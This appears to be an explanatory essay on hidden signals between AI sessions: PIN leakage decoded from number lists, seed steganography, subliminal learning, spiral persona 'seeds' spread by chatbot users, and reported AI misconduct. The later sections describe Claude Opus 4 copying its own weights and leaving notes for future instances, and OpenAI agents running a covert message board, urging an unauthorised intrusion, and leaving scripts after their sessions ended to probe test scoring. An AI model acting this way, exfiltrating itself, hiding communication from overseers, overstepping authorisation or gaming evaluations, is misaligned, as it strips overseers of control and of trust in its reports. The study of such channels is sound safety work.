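Near-copies might have explained the result, since a model with the PIN 1234 in its prompt could tend to write 1243 or 1236. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%. Accuracy was higher, at 81.2%, for requests for made-up software identifiers, but about 56% of those replies contained the PIN, so they provide little evidence of hidden leakage.

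### Finding one PIN among 10,000

Picking the right PIN out of all 10,000 takes more text. On 12 practice PINs, the method never succeeded with one or three lists, but it found six with 20 lists. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested it, with no further changes, on 50 new PINs, using about 20 lists per PIN. All the lists had passed the filter for near-copies. The method recovered 24 of the 50 PINs exactly, and an attacker allowed five guesses per PIN would have recovered 36.

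Scoring every PIN on 20 lists would take 200,000 runs of the model for each secret, so the researchers first narrowed the search to about 300 candidates. In four of the 50 cases, the right PIN was not among them, so a complete search might have done slightly better.

The leak disappeared when the model had little to choose from, a limitation watermarks share. When asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy in the five-way test fell to chance, 20%.

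Secrecy instructions reduced the leak but didn't stop it. In one run, accuracy was 79.2% with the ordinary instruction. Telling the model not to let the password affect the numbers lowered it to 60.0%, telling it to act as if there were no password lowered it to 50.4%, and warning it of an audit for leaks lowered it to 44.0%, still more than double the chance rate. One reason may be that the PIN stays active inside the network while the model works on the list. As Qwen began to write, a simple classifier could read the PIN's first digit from the network's internal activity with 97.8% accuracy.

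A model's refusal to disclose a secret is poor evidence that its text contains no trace of the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, including a demand to repeat the entire system prompt. Decoding programs still found traces of the number in the models' other replies.

These experiments favor the attacker in one respect, because both the secret and the text are numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test passwords that contain letters or replies in ordinary prose, which they leave to later work. A PIN may well leave a fainter trace in a recipe than in a list of random numbers.

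### The reader's copy of the model

The reader in the PIN experiment needs the weights of the model that wrote the list. When two other models, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, scored Qwen's lists, both were much less accurate than Qwen itself. Yet Phi and OLMo also leaked PINs through their own lists: in a seven-way test, where chance is 14.3%, Qwen identified the PIN behind its own lists 68.6% of the time, Phi 59.1% and OLMo 44.3%. The trace a PIN leaves depends on tendencies of the writing model that other models don't share.

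The reader also has to know the form of the secret and, at least approximately, the system prompt. Someone who found one of these lists on a website, without knowing which model wrote it or that a PIN was involved, would see only random-looking numbers.

People who use a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude don't have its weights. But some APIs reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens, which give an outsider much more information than the text alone. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used such probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

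### A message in the random seed

A similar method can read a message sent on purpose. A sampler that picks tokens at random usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long fixed sequence. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed writes the same reply. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, used the seed as the hidden message. The sender sets the seed to any 32-bit number and generates a text, and the reader works out the seed from the text.

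In the weather sentence from the watermark example, if "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, the sampler writes "overcast" when the next random number is below 0.6 and "grey" otherwise. A reader who sees "grey" therefore knows that the number was at least 0.6. This rules out the roughly 60% of seeds whose sequences have a smaller number at that point.

A token with probability p rules out all but a fraction p of the wrong seeds, so it gives log₂(1/p) bits of information about the right one. A token that is certain to appear rules out none. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds. If every token had a probability of 50%, 32 tokens would leave about one wrong seed on average, and ten more would reduce that to about 0.001.

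Mächtle and colleagues tested all 2³² seeds on a graphics processor, using texts of up to 500 tokens from six open models. Given the prompt, they recovered the seed for 84.5% of the texts, and successful searches took 34 seconds on average. The recovery rate was 97.3% for English news stories but 56.7% for computer code, which has many forced tokens such as brackets and keywords.

The reader can also recover the seed without the prompt, but this takes more text. An empty prompt gives roughly the right ranges for many tokens, so the true seed fits more tokens than any wrong seed, though not all of them. At a fairly high temperature of 1.1, recovery almost never worked with 100 tokens, but for most combinations of model and kind of text it always worked by 600 to 800. At a temperature of 0.1, where nearly every choice is forced, it always failed. Recovery without the prompt also requires the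 sender to turn off a common filter on unlikely words.

Zamir's hidden messages require a modified sampler, whereas here the sender only chooses the seed, a number that the software already lets users set, and the text still follows the model's normal probabilities. In both experiments, the reader tries hidden inputs and keeps the one that best explains the text. By the biologists' definition, however, the seed is a signal because the sender chose it to inform the reader, while the trace of the PIN is only a cue.

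Recovering a hidden input doesn't reveal whether anyone meant to send it. If the software had drawn the seed at random, the reader could recover it just as easily but would learn nothing about the session, as with Mistral's randomly chosen watermark keys. If the software had taken the seed from the computer's clock, the reader could tell when the model wrote the text, and the user might not know that the text revealed this.

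### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a channel whose reader is a model in training. They called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with open models:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls, or some other animal. This model is the teacher.
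2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter rejects every reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. The student never sees the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A second student serves as a control, because training on numbers might by itself change a model's answers. It trains in the same way, but on lists from a model with no favourite animal.

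The students often adopted the teacher's preference. The effect was strongest for politicians, a category van der Weijden and colleagues added to the original animals. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student, which was given only numbers, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

The teacher's prompt also tells it to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal", which is close to a request to send something. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, confirmed that a teacher can also pass on a preference it acquired through fine-tuning, so the effect does not depend on this instruction.

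A person inspecting the lists would probably find nothing. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control teacher's. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the panda list 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both teachers overused the same numbers, such as 123 and 678. A habit also spread through training data in OpenAI's goblin loop, but a search for the word "goblin" could find it.

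Other experiments have extended the effect beyond numbers and favourites. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new kinds of training task it tested. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The training strengthened a skill the student already had to some degree.

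The preference doesn't always transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students, including those whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, also became less likely than the control to name their teacher's preferred animal.

### Why the student usually has to share the teacher's base model

Cloud's team found that transfer generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and gave a mathematical reason. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. For any set of inputs, this changes the outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix describing how the outputs change with each weight.

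The student starts from the base model and takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference between them, that step is

δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change unless that change has no effect on these outputs. This is true for any inputs, including requests for numbers. But a student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

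The argument covers one small training step and assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs. In the experiments, the student trains for many steps, and only on numbers randomly sampled from the teacher. The argument also doesn't show that the student will move far enough to change its favourite animal. It explains why a shared base model helps, but not which numbers carry the preference.

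### Entangled tokens

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that certain numbers are linked to certain animals inside the model. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens but represents them with only a few thousand dimensions, so it can't keep them all independent. Raising the probability of one token therefore also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens. The paper calls such tokens entangled, and one of its pairs is "owl" and "087".

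On this account, a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly more often. The student learns to make "087" more likely, which also makes "owl" more likely. Zur and colleagues found that, for most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal appeared more often in lists from the teacher that loved it. They also produced the effect without any training. Telling Qwen that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%.

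This is consistent with the classifier barely recognising the panda lists. A number that is only slightly more common may be useless for judging one list but still affect a student that trains on 10,000 lists.

Rare tokens, including entangled numbers, seem to account for some of the transfer of a preference but not all of it. When Zur and colleagues let a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the rate at which students picked up its love of owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

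Later work has also found limits to the explanation. According to Blank and colleagues, a team led by Simon Schrodi found that students still picked up the preference from data without the entangled tokens. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested whether an animal and a number affect each other more when the model represents them similarly. Similarity predicted the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well than that of an 8-billion-parameter one. In two Qwen models, an apparent link between animals and numbers disappeared once Velmurugan accounted for the length of the numbers.

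Blank and colleagues offer a broader explanation. They found that a prompt about loving cats acts much like adding one fixed set of values, a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity for every list. Training on the lists gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but left the prompt in place, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, the preference still passed to the student.

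The steering vector also helps explain why preferences for some animals do not transfer. Adding the vector directly to Qwen did not make it name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn these preferences from numbers either. Entangled tokens could be one of the ways the vector affects the number lists.

### The objection from the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes largely from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines how complex this addition can be. They found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and weaker at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

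The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the default system prompt used in training, which begins "You are Qwen", and 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. When the researchers switched off the trained addition to the weights at just the word "Qwen", most of the preference disappeared. The model could therefore carry the preference into a later session and show little sign of it until the default prompt appeared.

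The sensitivity to prompts seriously limits what this channel can do, but the claim about LoRA has not held up. The best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, depends on the rank, and higher ranks need more data. With suitable settings and many more examples, the same Qwen model picks up the preference at every rank and with full fine-tuning.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also got the effect with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. To test whether the teacher and student need to share a base model, they then trained many students under different settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

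| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

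Even the last two rows are well above chance, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary, though it makes a large difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that made the student worse at ordinary language.

The same study offers some evidence that the frequencies of numbers matter. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, keeping each number as common as in the teacher's lists but destroying any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, but in four OLMo models only 5–36% did. Cloud's team had found that shuffling the numbers across GPT-4.1 nano's lists removed most of the effect. The signal that carries the preference therefore seems to differ between models.

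### Patterns that only some readers can find

The number lists do contain a statistical marker, but whether a reader can find it depends on which model's weights they have. In the PIN experiment, the mutual information between the list and the PIN is the same for every reader, but a reader with Qwen's weights can use much more of it than a reader with another model. Deleting unusual characters from the list would not change how much either reader can use.

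Neither channel requires the model to intend to send a signal, and the PIN leaked even though the model was told to keep it secret. This bears on Salem's hypothesis of a hidden memory that develops unprompted. The PIN experiment suggests that a model leaves something like a record without having to learn to, because a session's state affects its text anyway. Reading the record is harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed a separate program that ran the model thousands of times, and subliminal learning needs a training run.

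A later session of the same model has the right weights, but it can't necessarily recover the PIN from a pasted list, because the model doesn't compare how likely the list would have been under each of 10,000 other prompts when it processes the list. An agent could make that comparison if it had a copy of the weights and a computer to run them on. A pasted list might also sway a session without being decoded, as the number 23 swayed Qwen towards cats. But Zur and colleagues explicitly told Qwen to love that number, so an ordinary list would presumably have a much weaker effect.

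The surest defence, which Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend, is to keep secrets out of sessions that write text for outsiders, because the leak starts with what the model has in its input. They also tried adding random noise to the probabilities of number tokens. This seemed to reduce the leak, but they tested only six PINs, and the versions of the model they compared differed in numerical precision. A company can reduce the risk of subliminal learning by training the student from a different base model than the teacher's, but Tang's results show that some risk remains.

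## The spiral symbols posted by chatbot users

In the spring of 2025, people with no obvious connection to one another began posting very similar chatbot text on Reddit and other sites. It dealt with awakening, recursion and resonance, and was full of spirals and alchemical symbols. Some posts contained only symbols, and some users presented their posts as messages to other AIs. Most of the text seems to have come from GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT.

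The main investigation is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Adele Lopez published on the forum LessWrong on 11 September 2025. Lopez went through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand, avoiding AI tools in case they distorted the results. The search found many examples, but Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and came to treat triangular alchemical symbols as a good sign of it, so the sample can't show how common such symbols were in ordinary chats.

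Lopez cites a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. If one in 10,000 of them had mystical conversations with the chatbot, 19,000 people could post about the experience. Similar posts from a few hundred accounts are therefore weaker evidence of coordination than they might seem to someone who finds them all on one forum.

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the whole pattern before January 2025, then a few, then a sharp increase at the start of April. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing. Lopez mainly suspects an update on 27 March. ChatGPT's memory of past chats was introduced on 10 April, slightly too late to have started the increase, although users said it contributed. The version of GPT-4o that became notorious for flattery was released later still. The posts declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for a few days before bringing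 it back.

A surge in posts suggests a change in ChatGPT, because users' interest in mysticism is unlikely to have jumped in a single week. But the first public posts could also have prompted other people to try the same thing.

### Seeds and spores

In a typical case, a user reported that the chatbot had "awakened", and the user then began posting on behalf of a persona, a named character that the model maintained across replies. Lopez describes two kinds of text that many of these users then shared for use in other chats.

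A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chat. Most seeds describe the persona and push the model out of its usual role, often with text that imitates program code. A spore is a longer set of notes that defines a particular persona, so a user can restore it in a new chat or with another company's model. Users bring both into later sessions mainly by pasting them, but the product's memory feature can then retain them.

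In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later model that these communities considered less responsive, and got the right kind of persona about half the time. This figure is very rough, because if Lopez tried four seeds and two worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Lopez was also the only judge of the results and doesn't report trying other mystical prompts for comparison. Still, seeds probably work at least sometimes, since they are mostly plain instructions and chatbots are built to follow instructions.

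One commenter on Lopez's post compared a seed to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A prion passes on little information because the other proteins could already fold that way. If every seed produces much the same persona, a seed also carries little more information than an on/off switch. A spore that restores a persona's name, history and opinions carries far more, but in language that anyone can read.

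Another commenter asked a chatbot to condense its persona into a short "personality sigil", and reported that this text brought the persona back in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason before they answer tended to drop the character. The commenter would have had to compare the sigil with sigils for other personas to find out whether it described that persona or merely triggered a mystical one.

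### One message and five models

Lopez also tested whether the symbols had a meaning that models could read. She gave five models a message written almost entirely in emoji and other symbols, and told them only that it was intended for an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly denied seeing any meaning in it. The other four translated it, and Lopez found overlapping themes in their translations: the mind and heart should not be bound, awareness matters, and community is necessary. But she judged their fidelity to be "rather poor".

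Two lines of the message help explain the overlap and the poor fidelity. One was 🧭⛑📝 ⇒ 🗂💬, which shows a compass, a helmet and a memo, then an arrow to file dividers and a speech bubble. The other was 🩻🌀☍ = 🛠🫂, which equates an X-ray, a spiral and the astrological sign for opposition with tools and a hug. The table matches each line with the part of the translation it seems to correspond to.

| Model | Line with the compass | Line with the spiral |
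|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | Navigation, protection and recording lead to shared communication | Reflection and "the spiral of being" point to repair and unity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Communication works when it is guided, safe and recorded | People create together by joining structural insight with "creative chaos" |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Finding a path and documenting it | Making connections through empathy and tools |
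| Kimi K2 | Before publishing, know the direction, protect yourself and take minutes | Pair diagnostic data with care for the people affected |

All four readings of the compass line follow from the pictures. The readings of the other line vary more, and the spiral seems to be part of the reason. One translation renders it as "the spiral of being", another probably renders it as "creative chaos", and the other two contain no obvious equivalent. If the models shared a code in which the spiral had a fixed meaning, it should have been one of the easier symbols to agree on. Kimi also read the whole message as practical advice about protecting human imagination while machines help people think.

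Lopez likewise thinks the message mostly uses the emoji that best fit each idea, with mathematical symbols as a rough grammar. Models have learned these ordinary associations well. In *Emojis Decoded* (2024), ChatGPT explained the 50 most frequently used emoji without context, and most of its explanations overlapped with those in Emojipedia, a reference site written by people.

Even without a private code, models could agree on what a symbol means more than people do. In *On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji* (2022), people described single emoji in one word. They agreed completely on 16 emoji, but for 55 their answers were no more alike than randomly chosen words. *Human vs. LMMs* (2024) gave a similar task to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and found that its repeated answers varied less than people's. Those repeated answers all came from one model, so they don't show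 how well different models agree.

The translation test lacked three controls that could have shown whether the models were reading a private code or relying on these associations. One was to show the models the same symbols in random order. If they still found themes of freedom and awareness, those themes would have come from the individual pictures or from the hint that the message was for an AI. Another was to ask people who had never seen such posts to translate the message. If their translations were similar, reading it would not require special knowledge that models share.

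The third is a message whose original meaning is known. Without one, Lopez could judge how closely the translations agreed but not whether any was correct. She also redid some translations after noticing she had left characters out of the message, and she sometimes asked follow-up questions, so the four translations weren't produced in exactly the same way.

Lopez found a clearer case of a message that the people passing it on probably couldn't read. Two personas, whose users were apparently copying messages between them, exchanged program-like text containing a function for base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The rest of their conversation was in base64. Errors in the encoding suggest that the models produced it without running a program. But base64 is a public standard with no secret key, and Lopez decoded the messages, which included commitments to non-violence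 and the preservation of life.

### Spirals between copies of Claude

Similar themes appeared in tests where no user could have supplied them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, describes 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In at least 90% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift into, and reported that it arose without intentional training.

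The spiral emoji appeared in 33 of the 200 transcripts (16.5%), which made it the eleventh most widespread emoji. The most widespread, a shooting star with a trail (💫), appeared in 65.5%. The 200 transcripts averaged 15 spirals each, or about 3,000 in total, but a single transcript contained 2,725 of them. The other 32 transcripts with spirals had about nine each.

That one transcript probably shows a feedback loop. Each copy of Claude read the other's messages before writing, and symbols already in the text make more of them likely. In an excerpt Anthropic published, one copy writes rows of five spirals and the other does the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions the broader explanation that each copy repeats its partner's tendencies slightly more strongly. If every reply strengthened a theme by 10%, the theme would be about 17 times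 as strong after 30 replies.

The drift also took time. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they typically stopped after about seven turns, before reaching the emoji and silence. Many of the users Lopez studied had talked to their personas for weeks, so a similar loop had far more time to develop.

Later research shows that the tendency is common but not universal. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not reach it. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the transcripts, and another judge might have classified some of them differently. They also didn't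 test GPT-4o, and the only OpenAI model in these conversations was GPT-4.1 nano.

Ko and Geiping had copies of each model debate one another on 20 controversial topics and found that each model settled into its own style. When they paired different models, some changed more than others, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. If a user pastes messages back and forth between two companies' chatbots, one model could therefore pick up the other's mystical style.

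The themes are also older than the 2025 posts. In a comment on Lopez's post, John David Pressman listed recurring motifs that he and others had seen in the output of earlier models, including recursion, weaving, holograms and the void. One of his examples, from Meta's Llama 2, dates from September 2023. Pressman thinks models use such images to describe what it is like to generate text. But they may simply be reusing images from science fiction and internet horror, which other commenters thought had inspired some of the examples.

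### What users added

A tendency in the models can explain why strangers saw similar themes, but users also influenced what their chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one user who supplied a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence, and another who developed a new form of mysticism while writing stories about cosmology with the chatbot. In such cases, the earlier conversation is enough to explain a later mystical reply.

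Just asking for a seed may be enough to bring out the themes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a model write instructions designed to spread from one AI agent to another. Of the resulting texts, 96% referred to consciousness or persistence, and 29% to resonance, echoes or mirrors. After the researchers removed wording from the request that might have suggested these themes, the figures fell to 53% and 23%. Most other models they tested tended to produce similar themes. The researchers didn't count spirals, but their results suggest that two strangers who each asked a chatbot to help "awaken" others could easily get similar text.

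People copying each other probably made the posts more uniform. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* quotes the welcome message of one Reddit group, which describes conversations where "symbols emerge unbidden". A newcomer who reads this knows what to look for and may ask a chatbot about it. Lopez notes that some users were upset to find others had apparently stolen their ideas, and takes this as evidence that the themes arose independently. That seems right for the broad themes but is harder to judge for particular symbols. Anthropic's counts cover emoji, so they provide no evidence that models tend to use alchemical triangles without prompting.

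People also chose which replies to post. A reply with a dramatic declaration and a row of symbols is more likely to be posted on Reddit than a dull one, and other users can copy only what they see. This could make a symbol that is rare in chats look common online.

GPT-4o accounts for a large share of the cases partly because it was so widely used. Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have produced most of ChatGPT's cases even if all the models had been equally prone to producing them. But Lopez traced almost every case to ChatGPT and thought GPT-4o was the only model that took on these personas without prompting, which suggests that it was unusually prone to doing so.

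Some users also hoped to reach future models by publishing long manifestos for companies to include in their training data. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that such material could reinforce itself through training. It gives the example of a fake eye condition that academics described in two bogus papers and chatbots later presented as real. However, training on such posts can't explain the surge of April 2025, because hardly any existed yet.

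### The parasite comparison

Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs and lead users to spread more personas. Like biological parasites, they can do this without intending to. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas act deliberately or deserve moral concern.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in the comments that the comparison leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a chatbot is sentient and suffering has an ordinary reason to post its appeals, which is to help it. Calling this person an infected host would be like explaining the spread of Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the comparison applies only where a persona causes real harm, and that a host's good intentions don't make the relationship harmless. She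 also thought that personas encouraged an inflated sense of importance in their users, while another commenter thought they more likely reinforced an existing one.

The objection is strong when applied to the spread, because what people wanted to do can explain every step that Lopez documents. Lopez told Rolling Stone, according to Gizmodo, that the AI systems are not coordinating and that people are organising themselves around them. Good intentions don't settle the separate question of harm.

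*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, argues that what spreads is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a harmful pattern. The essay predicts that these patterns will specialise, with some sustaining long relationships and others spreading quickly on Reddit, for example. It also predicts that spirals and alchemical symbols will change more readily than the tendency to continue or spread. If the posts still looked much the same in late 2026, that would count against the comparison with parasites. The laboratory studies published since the essay don't measure what users post, so they can't show whether the comparison holds.

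The essay also lists reasons the analogy might fail. Pieces of text can recombine far more freely than genes, and companies can retire or retrain the models a pattern depends on. For the spiral, the comparison makes a secret message less necessary as an explanation. If people find the symbol striking and copy it, that is enough to explain why it keeps appearing, whether or not any model can read it.

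### The text that people carried

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how well copied text can influence one session after another. AI agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. They then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The researchers gave the first agent a text with instructions for each reader to do something, such as create a file advertising a made-up cryptocurrency, and to pass the text on.

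The infection rate depended heavily on where the text was stored. When an agent saved it in a file that the software automatically inserted into the system prompt, it infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. When the agent saved it elsewhere, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never brought it up. A ChatGPT user who puts a spore in the custom instructions may similarly get a more persistent persona than one who keeps it in a document, because custom instructions are also inserted automatically.

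The text also tended to change when agents put it in their own words. In one chain, an appeal for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a general promise to treat other minds as real. Texts with an instruction to copy them word for word survived better. People who paste a spore into a new chat avoid this problem, because they copy it exactly.

In this setting, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the infections completely. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence of much success. On Reddit, people chose the text, posted it and pasted it into new chats.

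People therefore carried signals between sessions by passing on the seeds and spores. Text from one session could change how another behaved, mostly because it contained readable instructions or a description of a character. The spirals and triangles in that text may have helped set its tone, but Lopez's test doesn't show that they had a meaning hidden from people.

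## Whether models leave signals for later sessions unasked

People carried the spiral posts from one chat to another. An AI agent that can write files and run commands can do this without a person, by leaving text where a later session will find it. Agents often leave such text for ordinary reasons. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that notes are an easy way for an agent to keep track of a long task after it has lost part of its earlier text.

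A note is more surprising if the task didn't call for it and the agent left it for sessions with other tasks. But a model that can leave such notes may rarely do so, and later sessions may never read the ones it leaves.

### Notes by Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found cases of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in order to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo gave no count in its summary and thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice.

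The tests made such behaviour more likely. Most of them included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. The early version also obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily, a fault that Anthropic had not yet reduced.

A month later, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) described one of these notes, this time written by the released version of Opus 4. In a made-up scenario about a social network, the model copied what it took to be its own weights to a server meant for its replacement, then checked the file size to make sure the copy had worked. It then wrote a policy recommendation for the "new" model, which it noted was "actually still me", and copied that to the server too.

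This note was left openly, in plain English, in a file called trendtalk_policy_recommendation.txt. In another test, the early version tried to hide copies of a model by saving them under names such as .hidden_ethics_model.bin. Ordinary file listings omit names that begin with a dot, but any administrator knows how to display them.

Apollo Research reports that both versions left notes for their successors "very regularly" in this kind of scenario, but it doesn't describe any successor reading one.

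Anthropic saw a similar note in its own test. Opus 4 found planted evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group. It sent a copy of its weights to an outside server, then wrote a log of its reasons as documentation "for future instances" and signed it "Claude instance #7433".

Another test looked at how a model responds to notes it finds. A system prompt told Opus 4 that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers and that a file contained notes on its progress, and it told Opus 4 to carry on. Opus 4 read the file and continued with the plan without questioning it. The test shows that Opus 4 would act on notes it took for its own, but it doesn't show a note passing from one session to another, because no earlier session had written the notes. Another model had invented the details for the test.

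### The message board at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", with instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints. The essay *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that a "future version" might be the same agent an hour later, still on the same task, and argues that ordinary note-taking is the more likely explanation.

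OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) removed much of the doubt. It describes how agents in a hacking test escaped their isolation that July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another for two months.

An agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May. It needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and it reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy. The agents all got their software from a shared store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent saved a file there with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and later added their own requests and replies. The task didn't include instructions to exchange messages, and OpenAI had meant the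 agents to work separately.

In early July, heavy use by agents brought Artifactory down, and OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the store. On 8 July, agents in the hacking test started leaving messages again, this time in the names of folders they created.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

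Agents also consistently began the messages with the marker "zz". Their usual tool for listing folders sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so these names came first. The agent that started the board may have got the idea from a folder that happened to be called "zzhacked". Of the store's about 20 million entries, 1.2 million had the prefix. The investigators checked the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

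Someone who saw only the prefix "zz" could have taken it for a glitch. It was a signal by the biologists' definition, since agents put it there so that other agents would notice the message. The prefix indicated only that an entry was a message, and the details followed in squashed but readable English.

### What the readers did

OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts or answers, so the investigators could follow messages from writer to reader. In one case, an agent made a folder as its personal inbox. About seven minutes later, another agent inspected the folder, reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention" (METR's paraphrase), and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries.

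In a more troubling example described by OpenAI, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

Many of these agents ran at the same time, so part of the traffic was closer to a conversation than to a message left for later. But OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and these could read what earlier ones had posted. After 13 July, another group found the board and adopted a method the first group had developed for signing messages to prove who sent them.

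Some agents also arranged for messages to go out after their sessions had ended. They were trying to find out how the test scored their answers, but each agent shut down once it submitted one, so they left scripts that would report to the board when the scoring program opened a certain file. METR counted 351 messages connected with these scripts. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that leaving the script would be altruistic. In the thin sense of "intend" used earlier, this agent intended a signal, because its choice depended on what later readers could do with the information.

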